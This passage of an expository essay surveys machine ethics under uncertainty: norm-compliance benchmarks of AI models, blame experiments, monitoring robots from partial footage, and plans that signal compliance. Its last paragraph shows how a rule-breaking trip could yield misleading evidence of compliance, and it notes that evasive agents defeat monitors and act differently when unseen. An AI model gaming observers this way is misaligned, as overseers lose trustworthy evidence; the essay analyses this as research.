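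A robot that could have looked and did not is not always at fault. In the drug case, suppose a designer who wanted to save time set the penalty for testing at 40 instead of 5. Testing is then worth 60, less than the 70 for drug A, so the robot skips the test and gives A. The robot has chosen correctly by the values it was given. The mistake is in the penalty, and whether the designer deserves blame depends on whether she knew, or should have known, that it was too high.

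This also makes the epistemic condition useful to someone who thinks that robots can never deserve blame. She can apply it to the people who decided what the robot would be able to find out. (Several computer scientists have proposed formulas for how much blame an uncertain agent deserves.)

### Not knowing the rule

A robot can also have the facts but lack the relevant norm. A delivery robot makes an error of fact if it mistakes an occupied office for an empty one, and an error about norms if it sees the occupants clearly but has no rule against interrupting them.

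Ignorance of norms is a much more doubtful excuse for a person. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a Nazi doctor who honestly believes that his prisoners' suffering counts for nothing. The reviewer argues that the prisoners had a right not to be treated this way, whatever the doctor believed, and objects that Zimmerman's revised view makes that right depend on whether he appreciated the value of their suffering. Uncertainty about values does seem to matter in some less extreme cases. In another example from the review, Jill must choose between a partial cure and two complete ones. Making one complete cure would kill a dog, and making the other would wipe out a species of lichen. A trusted adviser tells her that one of these would destroy something of immense importance, but not which. Although Jill knows all the ordinary facts, she has good reason to choose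 the partial cure.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current planning software recognises the norms that apply to it. It uses 550 simulated scenes, seen from a robot's point of view, in which the robot can reach an ordinary goal by following a social norm or by breaking one. For example, it can reach the other side of a road by using the crossing or by cutting straight across. Everything that makes the norm relevant is visible, but the instructions state only the goal. The scenes cover eleven kinds of task, including waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and washing used dishes.

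Zhao and colleagues gave every scene to three AI models that take in images and text: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model planned a sequence of actions under three conditions that differed only in the cue about the norm. With no cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the instructions named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the specific rule.

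The rise suggests that the models could often follow a norm they had failed to apply unprompted. In the dishwashing scenes, they never complied without a cue, but they complied in 42.7% of trials once they had the rule. In a further test, describing the relevant objects and their locations to Gemini 3 Pro, without stating a rule, raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%, although Zhao and colleagues did not separately check that those norms were relevant. The main difficulty may therefore have been recognising which visible details mattered. This differs from ordinary ignorance of the facts or ignorance of the norm, and more cameras would not have fixed it.

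Even when given the specific rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials. Some of the remaining failures came from pursuing the goal at the expense of the norm, or the reverse. The scenes lack the sensor noise a real robot faces, and social norms differ between cultures, so the percentages don't measure how often a robot would misbehave in a real house. Still, they weaken one excuse for manufacturers, because if stating a rule takes little effort and makes compliance much more likely, leaving it out resembles skipping the test in the drug case. But nobody can state a rule for every situation in advance, so the robot also needs some ability to recognise norms for itself.

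### Ranking violations by severity

A robot that knows its norms still has to apply them when it doesn't know what its actions will lead to. Forbidding every action that might violate a norm would leave it almost nothing to do. Forbidding only actions whose probability of violating a norm exceeds some limit requires someone to choose the limit. The robot could instead minimise the expected total of penalties assigned to violations, but if an injury has a penalty of 10 and a death has a penalty of 100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which few people would accept.

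In *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum avoid the single scale by ranking violations by severity. They use a normative decentralised POMDP, a version of the POMDP for a team whose members each have their own partial observations and follow a joint plan. Its rewards represent levels of compliance with norms. Some of these norms are contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken.

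One example is a team guarding a harbour. A drone must always watch the restricted area, and if no drone is watching it, a helicopter must. If an unauthorised boat enters, someone must intercept it, and if nobody does, someone must report it to headquarters. The drone should also keep its location secret, but intercepting the boat would reveal its position. If the helicopter is low on fuel, the drone should intercept, because giving away its location is among the least serious violations.

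Gasparini and colleagues prefer one situation to another if the first respects some norm that the second breaks, and if each norm that only the first breaks is less serious than some norm that only the second breaks. Many minor violations therefore can't outweigh a serious one. The planner reduces the most serious violations as far as it can, then reduces less serious ones without undoing that reduction. The method doesn't require the robots to know the state of the harbour, so a plan can be good on the evidence and still end in a violation.

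### Judging a choice from its possible outcomes

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, have a machine imagine looking back on each choice from every way it could turn out. They take the idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the available actions and every way each could turn out, with probabilities.
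2. For each outcome, state an argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Compare that argument with the arguments for the other actions. One argument attacks another if its outcome was better by some moral principle and its action was also the better bet by that principle beforehand.
4. Add up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes. The total is the action's acceptability, and the machine picks the action with the highest total.

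This gives the evidence-relative answer in the case of the three drugs without a test. Suppose the robot gives A, and B turns out to have been the cure. A critic can object that B would have been worth 100 instead of 70, but the attack fails because B had worse prospects beforehand, so A has an acceptability of 1. If the robot gives B and the patient dies, the attack from the argument for A succeeds because A had both the better outcome and the better prospects. B and C therefore each have an acceptability of 0.5.

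Once the test is available, it is better than A in both respects, 95 to 70, and A's acceptability drops to 0. The test has an acceptability of 1, so the robot runs it. However, gambling on B without testing still scores 0.5, because if B cures the patient, the result is better than any the test can lead to. The right action gets the highest score here, but the scores would be a poor guide to how bad the other choices are.

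The procedure can also combine different kinds of moral principle. In Kolker and colleagues' example, a university library system can recommend a useful book to a student, but only by using data about what other students borrowed. The recommendation raises her chance of passing a test from 30% to 54%. If only passing matters, the system recommends the book. When the programmers add a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, so the acceptability of recommending it falls to 0. Not recommending it still scores 0.3, because the student may pass without the book, so the system doesn't recommend it.

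*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure from single choices to whole plans. The paper tests it on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die. When the two lives have equal priority, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, even with an added rule against stealing. When Carla's life has strict priority, it has him wait at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. The result therefore depends heavily on a ranking that the planner is given. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to owners, regulators or the people affected.

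They recommend the planner only for small problems, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. The planner also assumes that the robot knows the present state and is uncertain only about what will happen next. This assumption causes no problem in the drug case, where not knowing which drug is the cure can be treated as a chance of a good or a bad result. It is a more serious limitation for a robot that must keep revising its estimates of where it is and who is nearby.

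## How people judge a robot whose knowledge and intentions they must guess

People can judge a medical robot by its evidence only if they know what evidence it had. A patient usually doesn't know this. She sees a machine with a head and two camera lenses, and she guesses what it has noticed and what it is trying to do. Some psychologists have studied how people make these guesses. Others have measured how much people blame a robot, usually after telling participants what the robot knew.

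### What people think a robot can see

In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke use the title phrase for the difficulty people have in judging what a robot knows about its surroundings through perception. A human colleague's senses work much like ours, so we can often tell what she has noticed from where she is looking. A robot might detect a person through smoke but miss a glass door, and people may not be able to predict either from its appearance.

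In *Do You See what I See?* (2020), the same two researchers tested 155 people with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter put a ball in one of two containers, drew a curtain in front of the robot, moved the ball to the other container and asked the robot where the ball was. The robot answered by pointing. Just before the robot moved, some viewers glanced at one of its arms. An eye tracker recorded these glances, which showed where the viewers expected the robot to point, and so whether they thought it knew the ball had moved.

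When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who glanced in advance expected the robot to point to the ball's old location. They assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, 4 of 10 expected it to point to the old location, which is close to what guessing would produce. The robot in the videos had no working vision, so the experiment measured only what people assumed about it.

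Another group saw the opaque curtain with containers that made distinctive noises, so a person behind it would have heard the ball move. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight viewers who glanced in advance credited the robot with hearing it. However, the arm they report in their results would mean the opposite under their own coding, so this finding needs checking before anyone relies on it.

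People learned from watching the robot. Over five trials, it either pointed correctly despite the opaque curtain or failed despite the transparent one. Viewers predicted its answer correctly 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second and about 70% or more on the remaining three. Telling people about the robot's abilities had a less certain effect. Those who first read a sentence such as "the robot can see through structures that are non-transparent to humans" were right in 63% of their predictions, against 44% for those who read nothing, but in so small a sample that difference could easily be chance. The information made a significant difference on the opaque-curtain trial alone. About 38% of viewers glanced in advance on a typical trial, so the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit from the information.

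A bystander who meets a delivery robot for the first time is in the same position as a viewer on the first trial. If the robot bumps into a child standing behind a glass door, the bystander may assume that it saw the child and drove on.

People can also credit a robot with too much insight into other people. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report a survey in which 155 people watched a video of a human trying to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball while the robot looked away. 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the human was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots generally keep track of objects and events, not of what people intend them to believe. The participants who attributed this belief to the robot were also less willing to accept unfair offers from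 it when dividing resources.

Experience may lead people to more complicated theories of what a robot perceives. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) describes how users of semi-autonomous cars explain what the car can sense. One user thought the car stopped in busy streets because it sensed everything at once and couldn't cope. Another avoided the autopilot in crowded tourist areas for a similar reason. Some believed that the car had a library of things it knew and could not see objects missing from it. These theories are based heavily on human attention and eyesight, but the users also recognised that the car perceives some things better than people do and others worse. Such theories can help users decide when to take the wheel, even if they are wrong about the software.

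It is unclear how far these findings extend to other robots and other people. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people generally attribute mental states to robots more readily than to computers but less readily than to humans. The tendency also depends on the person's age and motivation and on how the robot looks and behaves. People's reports sometimes conflict with their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for good questionnaires on the subject, kept 11, and found no standard one.

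Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that someone can ascribe a belief to a robot without thinking that the belief really exists. "It thinks the ball is on the left" may just be a convenient way to predict where the robot will point. The eye-tracking results therefore don't show that anyone thought Pepper had a mind.

### Inferring an intention from an act

What a robot could see matters partly because people use it to work out what the robot meant to do. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz describe how people's inferences about a person's intentions change with background information, even when the action is the same. About 75% of people who read that Sharon took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining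 doubt disappears. If they instead learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they conclude that it was an accident.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg, Levine and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a computational model of this kind of judgement. They applied it to trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it or stops it in a way that kills someone else. The model's observer starts with the options the agent had, the outcome of each, and some uncertainty about what the agent values. Like the observer in Lepers and colleagues' model, she works backwards from the choice to the values that would explain it. She then asks which outcomes the agent acted for, by considering what it would have done if the act had not produced them. (The exact definition of intention belongs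 with the formal accounts of blame.)

Suppose someone diverts a trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one. He intended the death if he would have left the trolley alone had the side track been empty, but not if he would have diverted it anyway. The model predicts how permissible people will find the act from both its outcomes and the inferred intention, so the same death counts more heavily against him if he intended it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain people's judgements of human agents in familiar and new versions of the trolley problem.

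In an invented case, the observer must also guess what the robot knew. A warehouse robot diverts a runaway cart from two workers onto a side track, where it injures a third. An emergency brake would have stopped the cart without hurting anyone. The observer has heard rumours of sabotage and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone programmed the robot to injure the third worker. She assumes that a sabotaged robot would divert the cart 90% of the time, while an ordinary robot that knew about the brake would nearly always use it and would divert the cart only 5% of the time.

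Out of 100 such robots, 20 would be sabotaged, and 18 of those would divert the cart, as would 4 of the 80 ordinary ones. The observer should therefore raise her estimate of sabotage from 20% to 18/22, or about 82%. But if the brake was outside the robot's field of view, 90% of ordinary robots would also divert the cart, since that was the best option they knew of. That makes 72 ordinary robots, so her estimate should stay at 20%. If she thinks the robot was as likely to have known about the brake as not, her estimate should be about 32%.

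A wrong guess about the robot's sensors can lead to a wrong guess about its intentions. An observer who assumes the robot could see the brake will probably conclude that it meant to hurt someone, and judge it much more harshly than she would judge a robot that was trying to save two people but missed a better way to do it.

Jackson and Williams observed that actual language software can lead people to misjudge a robot's intentions. In *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, they describe a robot that is told to "break her phone" when "her" could refer to either of two women. Many dialogue systems ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before the rest of the software has checked whether the action is allowed. The robot therefore asks whose phone it should break, although it might refuse to break either.

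Jackson and Williams showed people written or filmed dialogues in which a robot asked a clarifying question about an objectionable request. A control group saw the robot clarify a harmless request. Before and after, both groups said how permissible they thought the objectionable action was and how permissible they thought the robot considered it. After seeing the robot ask about the objectionable request, people concluded that it was more willing to break the norm. A person who asked the same question would normally be considering the act, but the robot had not yet begun to consider it. The participants also came to regard the action as more permissible. The study did not test a human speaker, so its results don't show whether people would have drawn a stronger conclusion about a person.

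### Knowledge and blame

In most experiments on blame, researchers tell participants what the robot knew, so participants don't have to guess. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and the story stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

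Knowledge mattered far more than the other factors. Stuart and Kneer measured each factor's influence as the share it explained of the variation in answers that the other factors left unexplained. For blame, this share was 0.22 for knowledge, 0.04 for the type of agent and less than 0.01 for the outcome. People judged the action wrong only when Jarvis knew about the pollution, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot.

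The robot got less blame than the human or the company when people fell ill. The robot that knew about the pollution also got less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented the illness. Stuart and Kneer suggest that actual harm may prompt people to look for a human to hold responsible. But the difference in blame only just reached statistical significance, and nobody had predicted it. In their second experiment, which used the farm scenario again, the outcome had no significant effect on how much people blamed the robot.

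Stuart and Kneer also asked whether people meant "knew" literally. Participants rated four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. They did not prefer the weaker wordings for the robot. This is some evidence that people don't speak of a robot's knowledge only figuratively. But half of the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement may partly reflect careful reading.

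Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, came closer to leaving the question open. All 347 participants read that a robot was aware of a 20% probability that a fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The robot came in three levels of sophistication. The simplest had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. The second also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could converse, and formed and tested hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" by association with a low battery.

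Participants were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, even though all three robots in the story had the same 20% estimate. They also blamed it much less. Their answers about the second and third robots did not differ significantly on either question, so imitating emotions seems to have made little difference. People apparently considered whether a machine with no concept of human health could understand the number it stored. The same question arises for the robot whose camera stored a picture of a warning label that it couldn't read.

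Kneer and Stuart identify the ability to model other minds as the threshold for blame. Their experiment can't establish that, because the second robot also gained new concepts and the ability to converse, and any of these three changes could explain the difference in blame.

People's judgements of how wrong the robot's action was did not depend on how sophisticated the robot was. Many participants therefore thought the simplest robot had acted wrongly but blamed it little, the same combination that philosophers defend for a machine without a mind. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which people did not judge the action wrong if the robot was ignorant of the harm. Participants may have thought the simplest robot had enough information to make its action wrong but too little understanding to deserve blame, or they may have been expressing disapproval of the whole arrangement.

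The second experiment also asked about the company that owned the robot. Participants judged the company more reckless, and its conduct more wrong, when it used the simplest version. Kneer and Stuart interpret this as a sign that blame moves from owners to sophisticated machines. However, the difference in blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants may also have simply judged the company's choice correctly, rather than shifting blame from the company to the robot, because putting a machine with no concept of human health in charge of a hazardous chemical is more careless than using one that has the concept.

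### Robots and people in the same dilemma

Other experiments compare how people judge robots and humans who face the same choice and have the same facts. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarises the work of Malle and his colleagues. In the first of these studies, a repairman or a robot could divert a runaway rail car, killing one person to save several others. People blamed the human more than the robot for diverting it, and the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Later studies repeatedly found that people blamed the robot more for doing nothing, but often blamed the two similarly for diverting the car. A Japanese study found the same pattern.

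The robot's appearance also mattered. When people saw pictures of different machines, they blamed humans, humanlike robots and AI systems without bodies more for acting than for doing nothing. They blamed only mechanical-looking robots more for doing nothing.

Starr and colleagues then asked about advice. In their story, a repairman must decide whether to divert a train, which would kill one miner and save four, and asks his assistant for an opinion. Of the 555 participants, 370 read about a robot assistant and 185 about a human one. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants gave an average of 5.3 to a robot that advised against diverting the train and 3.4 to a human who gave the same advice. When the advice was to divert it, the averages were 4.2 for the robot and 3.3 for the human, a gap too uncertain to count as evidence of a difference.

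When Starr and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, 38.9% of those who had read about the robot rejected the idea of blaming a robot at all. The researchers excluded them from these averages, which therefore describe only people who are willing to blame a robot. Presenting the averages as the public's reaction would be misleading.

In the story, both the repairman and the assistant have worked out what will happen on each track, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the extra blame for the robot. The robot is called "advanced" and "state-of-the-art", but there is no other description of how it reasons or what it values. Malle and colleagues have suggested that people may not allow robots the same moral justifications as humans. People may sympathise with someone who can't bring himself to send a train towards a miner, but not with a machine that doesn't send it.

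Experiments on other situations have produced conflicting results about whether robots get more blame than people. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, cites two on automated driving. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, the automated system got less blame. Franklin and colleagues found that automated drivers got more blame than human drivers in every situation they tested.

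### Autonomy and meeting the robot in person

People's beliefs about who was in control also affect blame. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and others less. Explanations reduced how much they blamed other people, but not how much they blamed the robot. According to NC State University, participants in a later study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan tended to blame the robot if they read that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. In both studies, participants learned how much the robot controlled, which is different from learning what it knew.

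*Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), a University of Washington release, describes an experiment in which participants had to guess what a physical robot knew and intended. The robot, a humanoid called Robovie, kept score during a scavenger hunt, miscounted, and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame.

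Some participants accused Robovie of lying or cheating. They had good evidence that the score was wrong, but without Robovie's records they couldn't tell a counting error from a decision to report a false number.

### From what people do to what they should do

Stuart and Kneer accept that people's willingness to blame robots doesn't show that robots deserve blame. They think it matters anyway because blame is a social practice, and if enough people blame machines, that will eventually have moral and legal significance even if it began as a mistake. That gives lawmakers and designers a reason to study the habit, but not to endorse it. For example, if jurors go easier on a company because its sales brochure makes its robot sound clever, a court has a reason to warn them about this effect.

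In the first farm experiment, people's judgements depended on what Jarvis knew and hardly at all on what happened. This seems to support the evidence-relative view of right and wrong, but a rating from 1 to 7 for "how wrong was the action" can't establish that view, because a participant may give a low number only to express that Jarvis had a good excuse.

None of these blame experiments asked people to estimate the probability that the robot knew something and then decide how much to blame it. A researcher could show participants the nurse's view of the hospital robot, with the same figures for permitted and forbidden errands, and ask first how likely it is that the errand is forbidden, then how much blame the robot deserves. If the people who overestimated the probability also blamed the robot more, correcting their arithmetic should make their judgements fairer, even if they still disagreed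 about whether a robot can deserve blame.

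## When what is seen fits both permitted and forbidden conduct

Even if the nurse gets her arithmetic right, she still doesn't know whether the robot is going to the ward that ordered the medicine or making a trip that nobody authorised, because what she saw in the back corridor fits both.

One definition of moral ambiguity starts with a list of every course of action that would have looked the same to the observer. If everything on the list is permissible, the robot did nothing wrong, even if she can't tell which course it took. If everything on the list is impermissible, it did something wrong, though she may not know what. The behaviour is morally ambiguous if the list contains both kinds.

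This definition does not depend on probability. The errand was ambiguous when the nurse put the chance of a forbidden one at 17%, and it would still be ambiguous at 1%. Taken strictly, the definition makes almost everything a partly seen robot does ambiguous, since a suspicious person can nearly always think of a forbidden errand that fits. An observer can rule out some explanations by working out which courses of action were impossible. The robot can help by acting in ways that a robot doing something forbidden would have no reason to.

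### Reconstructing what nobody saw

In Criado and Such's example of three robots in an office building, robot r1 starts in office a, r2 in d and r3 in e. In the first step, the cameras film only r1, which moves from a to b. In the second step, a camera films r3 leaving a. Because r3 started in e and makes one move per step, it must have moved from e to a in the first step. Robot r1 was still in a when that step began, so r3 broke the rule against entering an occupied office.

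No camera films r2 in either step, but the only corridors out of d lead to a and e, and each of those offices had a robot in it when the first step began. So r2 broke the rule whichever way it went. Criado and Such call r3's breach an identified violation, because the monitor can determine which forbidden action the robot took. They call r2's breach a discovered violation, because the monitor can determine only that the robot took one. A discovered violation can be enough to justify stopping the robot or watching it more closely. The monitor still records a specific action for r2, and in the example it records a move to e, although r2 went to a. Where the rules include a presumption of innocence, Criado and Such suggest recording the least serious violation that fits the observations.

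The conclusion about r2 assumes that every robot moves in every step. If r2 could have waited in d, its list would include a permissible option, and the monitor could not report a violation. It also matters for blame that r3 could have gone to f, which was empty, while r2 had no permissible move. Criado and Such say in a footnote that their monitor detects violations but does not determine who is responsible. They add that when an agent has only forbidden options, the norm may be badly designed. The agent may also have put itself in that position, like a driver who legally starts to overtake and then can't finish without speeding.

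They give two methods of reconstruction. In full reconstruction, the monitor lists every combination of moves that the unseen robots could have made together, discards those that conflict with what it knows about their positions before and after, and accepts only the moves that appear in every remaining combination. In the example, two combinations remain, and robot r3 moves from e to a in both, so the monitor accepts that move. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of unseen robots. Ten robots with four possible moves each could have made 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations.

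Approximate reconstruction handles each robot separately, so it checks only about 40 moves for the same ten robots. If a robot had only one possible move, the monitor records that move as the one made. If a robot had several possible moves and the rules forbid all of them, the monitor reports a discovered violation. This method is much faster, but it can miss cases where one robot's action was possible only because of what another did at the same time.

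Criado and Such tested both methods in simulations. In buildings with up to 500 offices and cameras on 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the footage detected 31% of violations. Approximate reconstruction identified 40% and discovered another 12%. With cameras on 80% of the corridors, the totals were 78% without reconstruction and 95% with it. Full reconstruction was practical only in small buildings, where it did about as well as the approximate method. In separate random tests with several norms and actions that depended on one another, full reconstruction did 18% better on average.

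The building's layout mattered as much as the cameras. When the building had only as many corridors as offices, so that a robot usually had one way to go, approximate reconstruction identified 98% of violations, compared with 51% from footage alone. When corridors connected every pair of offices, it identified 49% and discovered 7%, compared with 42% from footage alone. A robot with more options is harder to judge from partial footage because more courses of action fit what the cameras recorded.

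These figures probably overstate how well the method would work against a robot trying to avoid detection, because the simulated robots moved at random. The monitor also has a correct map and assumes that actions always succeed. A real robot might try to leave d and fail, and the monitor would then report a violation that never happened.

The type of norm also affects what partial footage can prove. As with the half-metre rule for the hospital robot, one recording can prove that a robot broke a prohibition but not that it obeyed one. For an obligation, one recording can prove that the robot complied, but proving a breach requires a complete record of its actions in which the required one is missing. In the remaining cases, Criado and Such's monitor returns "unknown".

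The nurse would also get "unknown". The hospital robot could have been on either errand, and she can't rule out either one without more evidence.

### Different reasons for the same breach

Reconstruction might establish that a driverless taxi broke the speed limit, but not why. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines disobedience as intentional violation of a norm and divides it into four types. A taxi that speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner commits direct disobedience. If it speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, it is making a justified exception. If it always speeds because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford the fines, it is trolling. The paper's example of the fourth type, civil disobedience, is activists openly posting images that a social media platform bans, to get the rule changed. An agent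 can also break a norm unintentionally, for example because it didn't know the norm existed.

A speed camera could record the same thing in every taxi case. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, direct disobedience depends on a low chance of being seen, while an agent making a justified exception would do the same whether or not anyone was watching. Trolls and protesters want people to see them. To tell these types apart, an observer would need to know how the taxi would have behaved with more or fewer witnesses, which a photograph doesn't show.

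Two of their other examples could mislead a bystander. A guide robot's owner tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, but the robot moves the opposite way because it has detected a car running the red light. Someone who hasn't noticed the car will think the robot is malfunctioning. In the other example, a man who has already had two beers tells his house robot to bring a third, but the robot's battery is low, so it goes to its charger instead. Slavkovik and colleagues count this as direct disobedience. A dinner guest might approve, thinking the robot had decided its owner had drunk enough.

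They also propose a procedure for an institution, such as a traffic authority, that has to respond to a breach. It records the event, the evidence and any reason the agent gives, and then sorts the case:

- If the agent's justification passes a check and the institution's policy allows a waiver, the breach is an exception, and the institution waives or reduces the penalty.
- If the agent has a valid excuse, the breach is unintentional.
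- If the agent breaks the rule openly, explains this as a protest and accepts the penalty, the breach is civil disobedience.
- If the agent breaks the rule openly, gives no reason and shows signs of wanting punishment, such as boasting, the breach is trolling.
- Any other breach is direct disobedience.

Missing evidence can make this procedure too lenient or too harsh. A justification must at least be relevant, fit the recorded account and contradict no reliable evidence. A taxi that falsely reported a medical emergency could pass if nobody had recorded what happened in the back seat. A taxi with a dying passenger but no way to report why it sped would fall into the last category, and its owner would pay the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the procedure on a working system. They assume that the institution makes no mistakes and leave the right of appeal for future work.

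### Avoiding the appearance of wrongdoing

The robot can also act in ways that leave less doubt. Benn and Grastien propose a broad constraint that robots should, roughly, avoid behaviour that could appear impermissible, even if it is permissible. They think robots need to convey that they understand moral rules and are committed to them, and that they may have to demonstrate this through their behaviour. Designers can adjust the constraint to account for preferences, probabilities and attitudes to risk.

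The hospital robot shows how an observer might use probabilities. Suppose the hospital programs it to use the main corridor on every permitted errand, while forbidden errands, which result from mistakes or misuse, still use the back corridor 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 errands, 960 now use the main corridor, and only 10 of those are forbidden. A nurse who sees the robot there should put the probability of a forbidden errand at about 1%. If she sees it in the back corridor, she can be sure the errand is forbidden.

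But on the morning when cleaners close the main corridor, every permitted errand will also use the back one, and a nurse who hasn't heard about the cleaners will be certain of something false. The benefit also disappears if people who misuse the robot learn to send it along the main corridor. She would then learn nothing from seeing it there and should return to her starting estimate of 5%.

A robot can also appear to be doing wrong because of what it says. People who heard a robot ask whose phone it should break thought it was more willing to break one. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) proposes that a robot check every possible meaning of an ambiguous request against its moral rules before replying. If it would refuse to break either phone, it has no reason to ask which one the speaker meant and can simply refuse.

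### Computing a plan that looks permissible

Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021), in *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, turn the constraint into a planning problem. They call a plan acceptable if it is permissible and an observer who saw only part of it would infer that it was permissible. They worry that ambiguity may reduce trust, waste effort and lead people to interfere unnecessarily, which can be dangerous. Legible motion, which makes a robot's goal obvious, would not be enough, because an observer can know where a truck is going without knowing whether it broke a rule on the way.

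In one example, a truck has to take a package from D to T and return to D at the lowest possible cost. It must not cross area C with the package on board, but it may cross C empty. At certain places, including B1, it can send a message at a cost of 0.1. The message gives only the truck's location, without a time or direction, and the observer receives it after the truck has returned.

The cheapest permissible plan is to drive through B1 to T, deliver the package and return through C. But if the truck carried the package through C and returned through B1, the observer would get the same message. She would know that the truck had been at B1, but not whether it still had the package then.

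A planner may not find a route that no forbidden route resembles, because there is nearly always some forbidden plan that would look the same, even if it means driving the package across C for no purpose before starting the real delivery. Grastien and colleagues deal with such plans by comparing costs. The observer assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it doesn't choose a plan that costs more than necessary. If breaking the rule would have looked the same but cost much more than keeping it, she can conclude that the robot kept it.

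The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest permissible plan, πₚ.
2. Find the cheapest impermissible plan that would look the same to the observer, πᵢ.
3. Accept πₚ if cost(πᵢ) − cost(πₚ) ≥ δ, where δ is a threshold that the designers choose.
4. Otherwise, exclude every plan that would give the observer this same evidence, and start again.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the road through C costs 4.9 in each direction and the road through B1 costs 5.1. A third road, also invented, goes over a hill. It costs 6 from D to T, which is mostly downhill, and 9 in the other direction. The truck can send one message per trip, either from B1 or from halfway along the hill road, and the threshold is 2.

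| What the observer receives | Cheapest permissible trip | Cheapest forbidden trip that looks the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 10.0 | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| A message from B1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0 |
| A message from the hill | 11.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |

The planner first evaluates sending no message. The lowest-cost permissible trip is then 10, but driving through C both ways costs 9.8, so an observer who receives nothing could reasonably suspect the truck of taking the forbidden route. The planner rejects this option and tries a message from B1, which also fails because the truck could have driven the same loop in the opposite direction at the same cost. With a message from the hill, the permissible trip costs 11, while a truck that had carried the package through C would have needed to climb the hill on the way back, at a total cost of 14. The difference is 3, so the planner accepts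 this route, which costs 1 more than the lowest-cost permissible trip.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If the designers had set it at 4, the hill route would have failed as well, and the truck would have had no acceptable plan. Someone would then have had to decide whether to send the truck anyway or leave the package undelivered.

Grastien and colleagues also show that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description. No method can solve all cases with memory that grows only as a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube.

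Some of the difficulty comes from tracking what the observer can't rule out. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a district allow about a million possible states, and her evidence may leave open any of a vast number of sets of these states. But hardness here refers to the worst cases. The example with three roads can be solved by hand in a few minutes, and a delivery company with a small network may never meet a hard case. Grastien and colleagues report preliminary experiments with their algorithm and discuss how to improve it.

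The algorithm considers only rule-breaking that saves money. Suppose someone in C would pay the truck's owner 5 for a look at the package. The owner could have the truck carry it through C, return over the hill and send the message from there. That trip costs 14, or 9 after the payment, which is less than the 11 for the permissible trip with the same message. The observer would wrongly conclude that the truck had kept the rule. (Training that rewards a robot for how its behaviour looks can create a similar incentive.)

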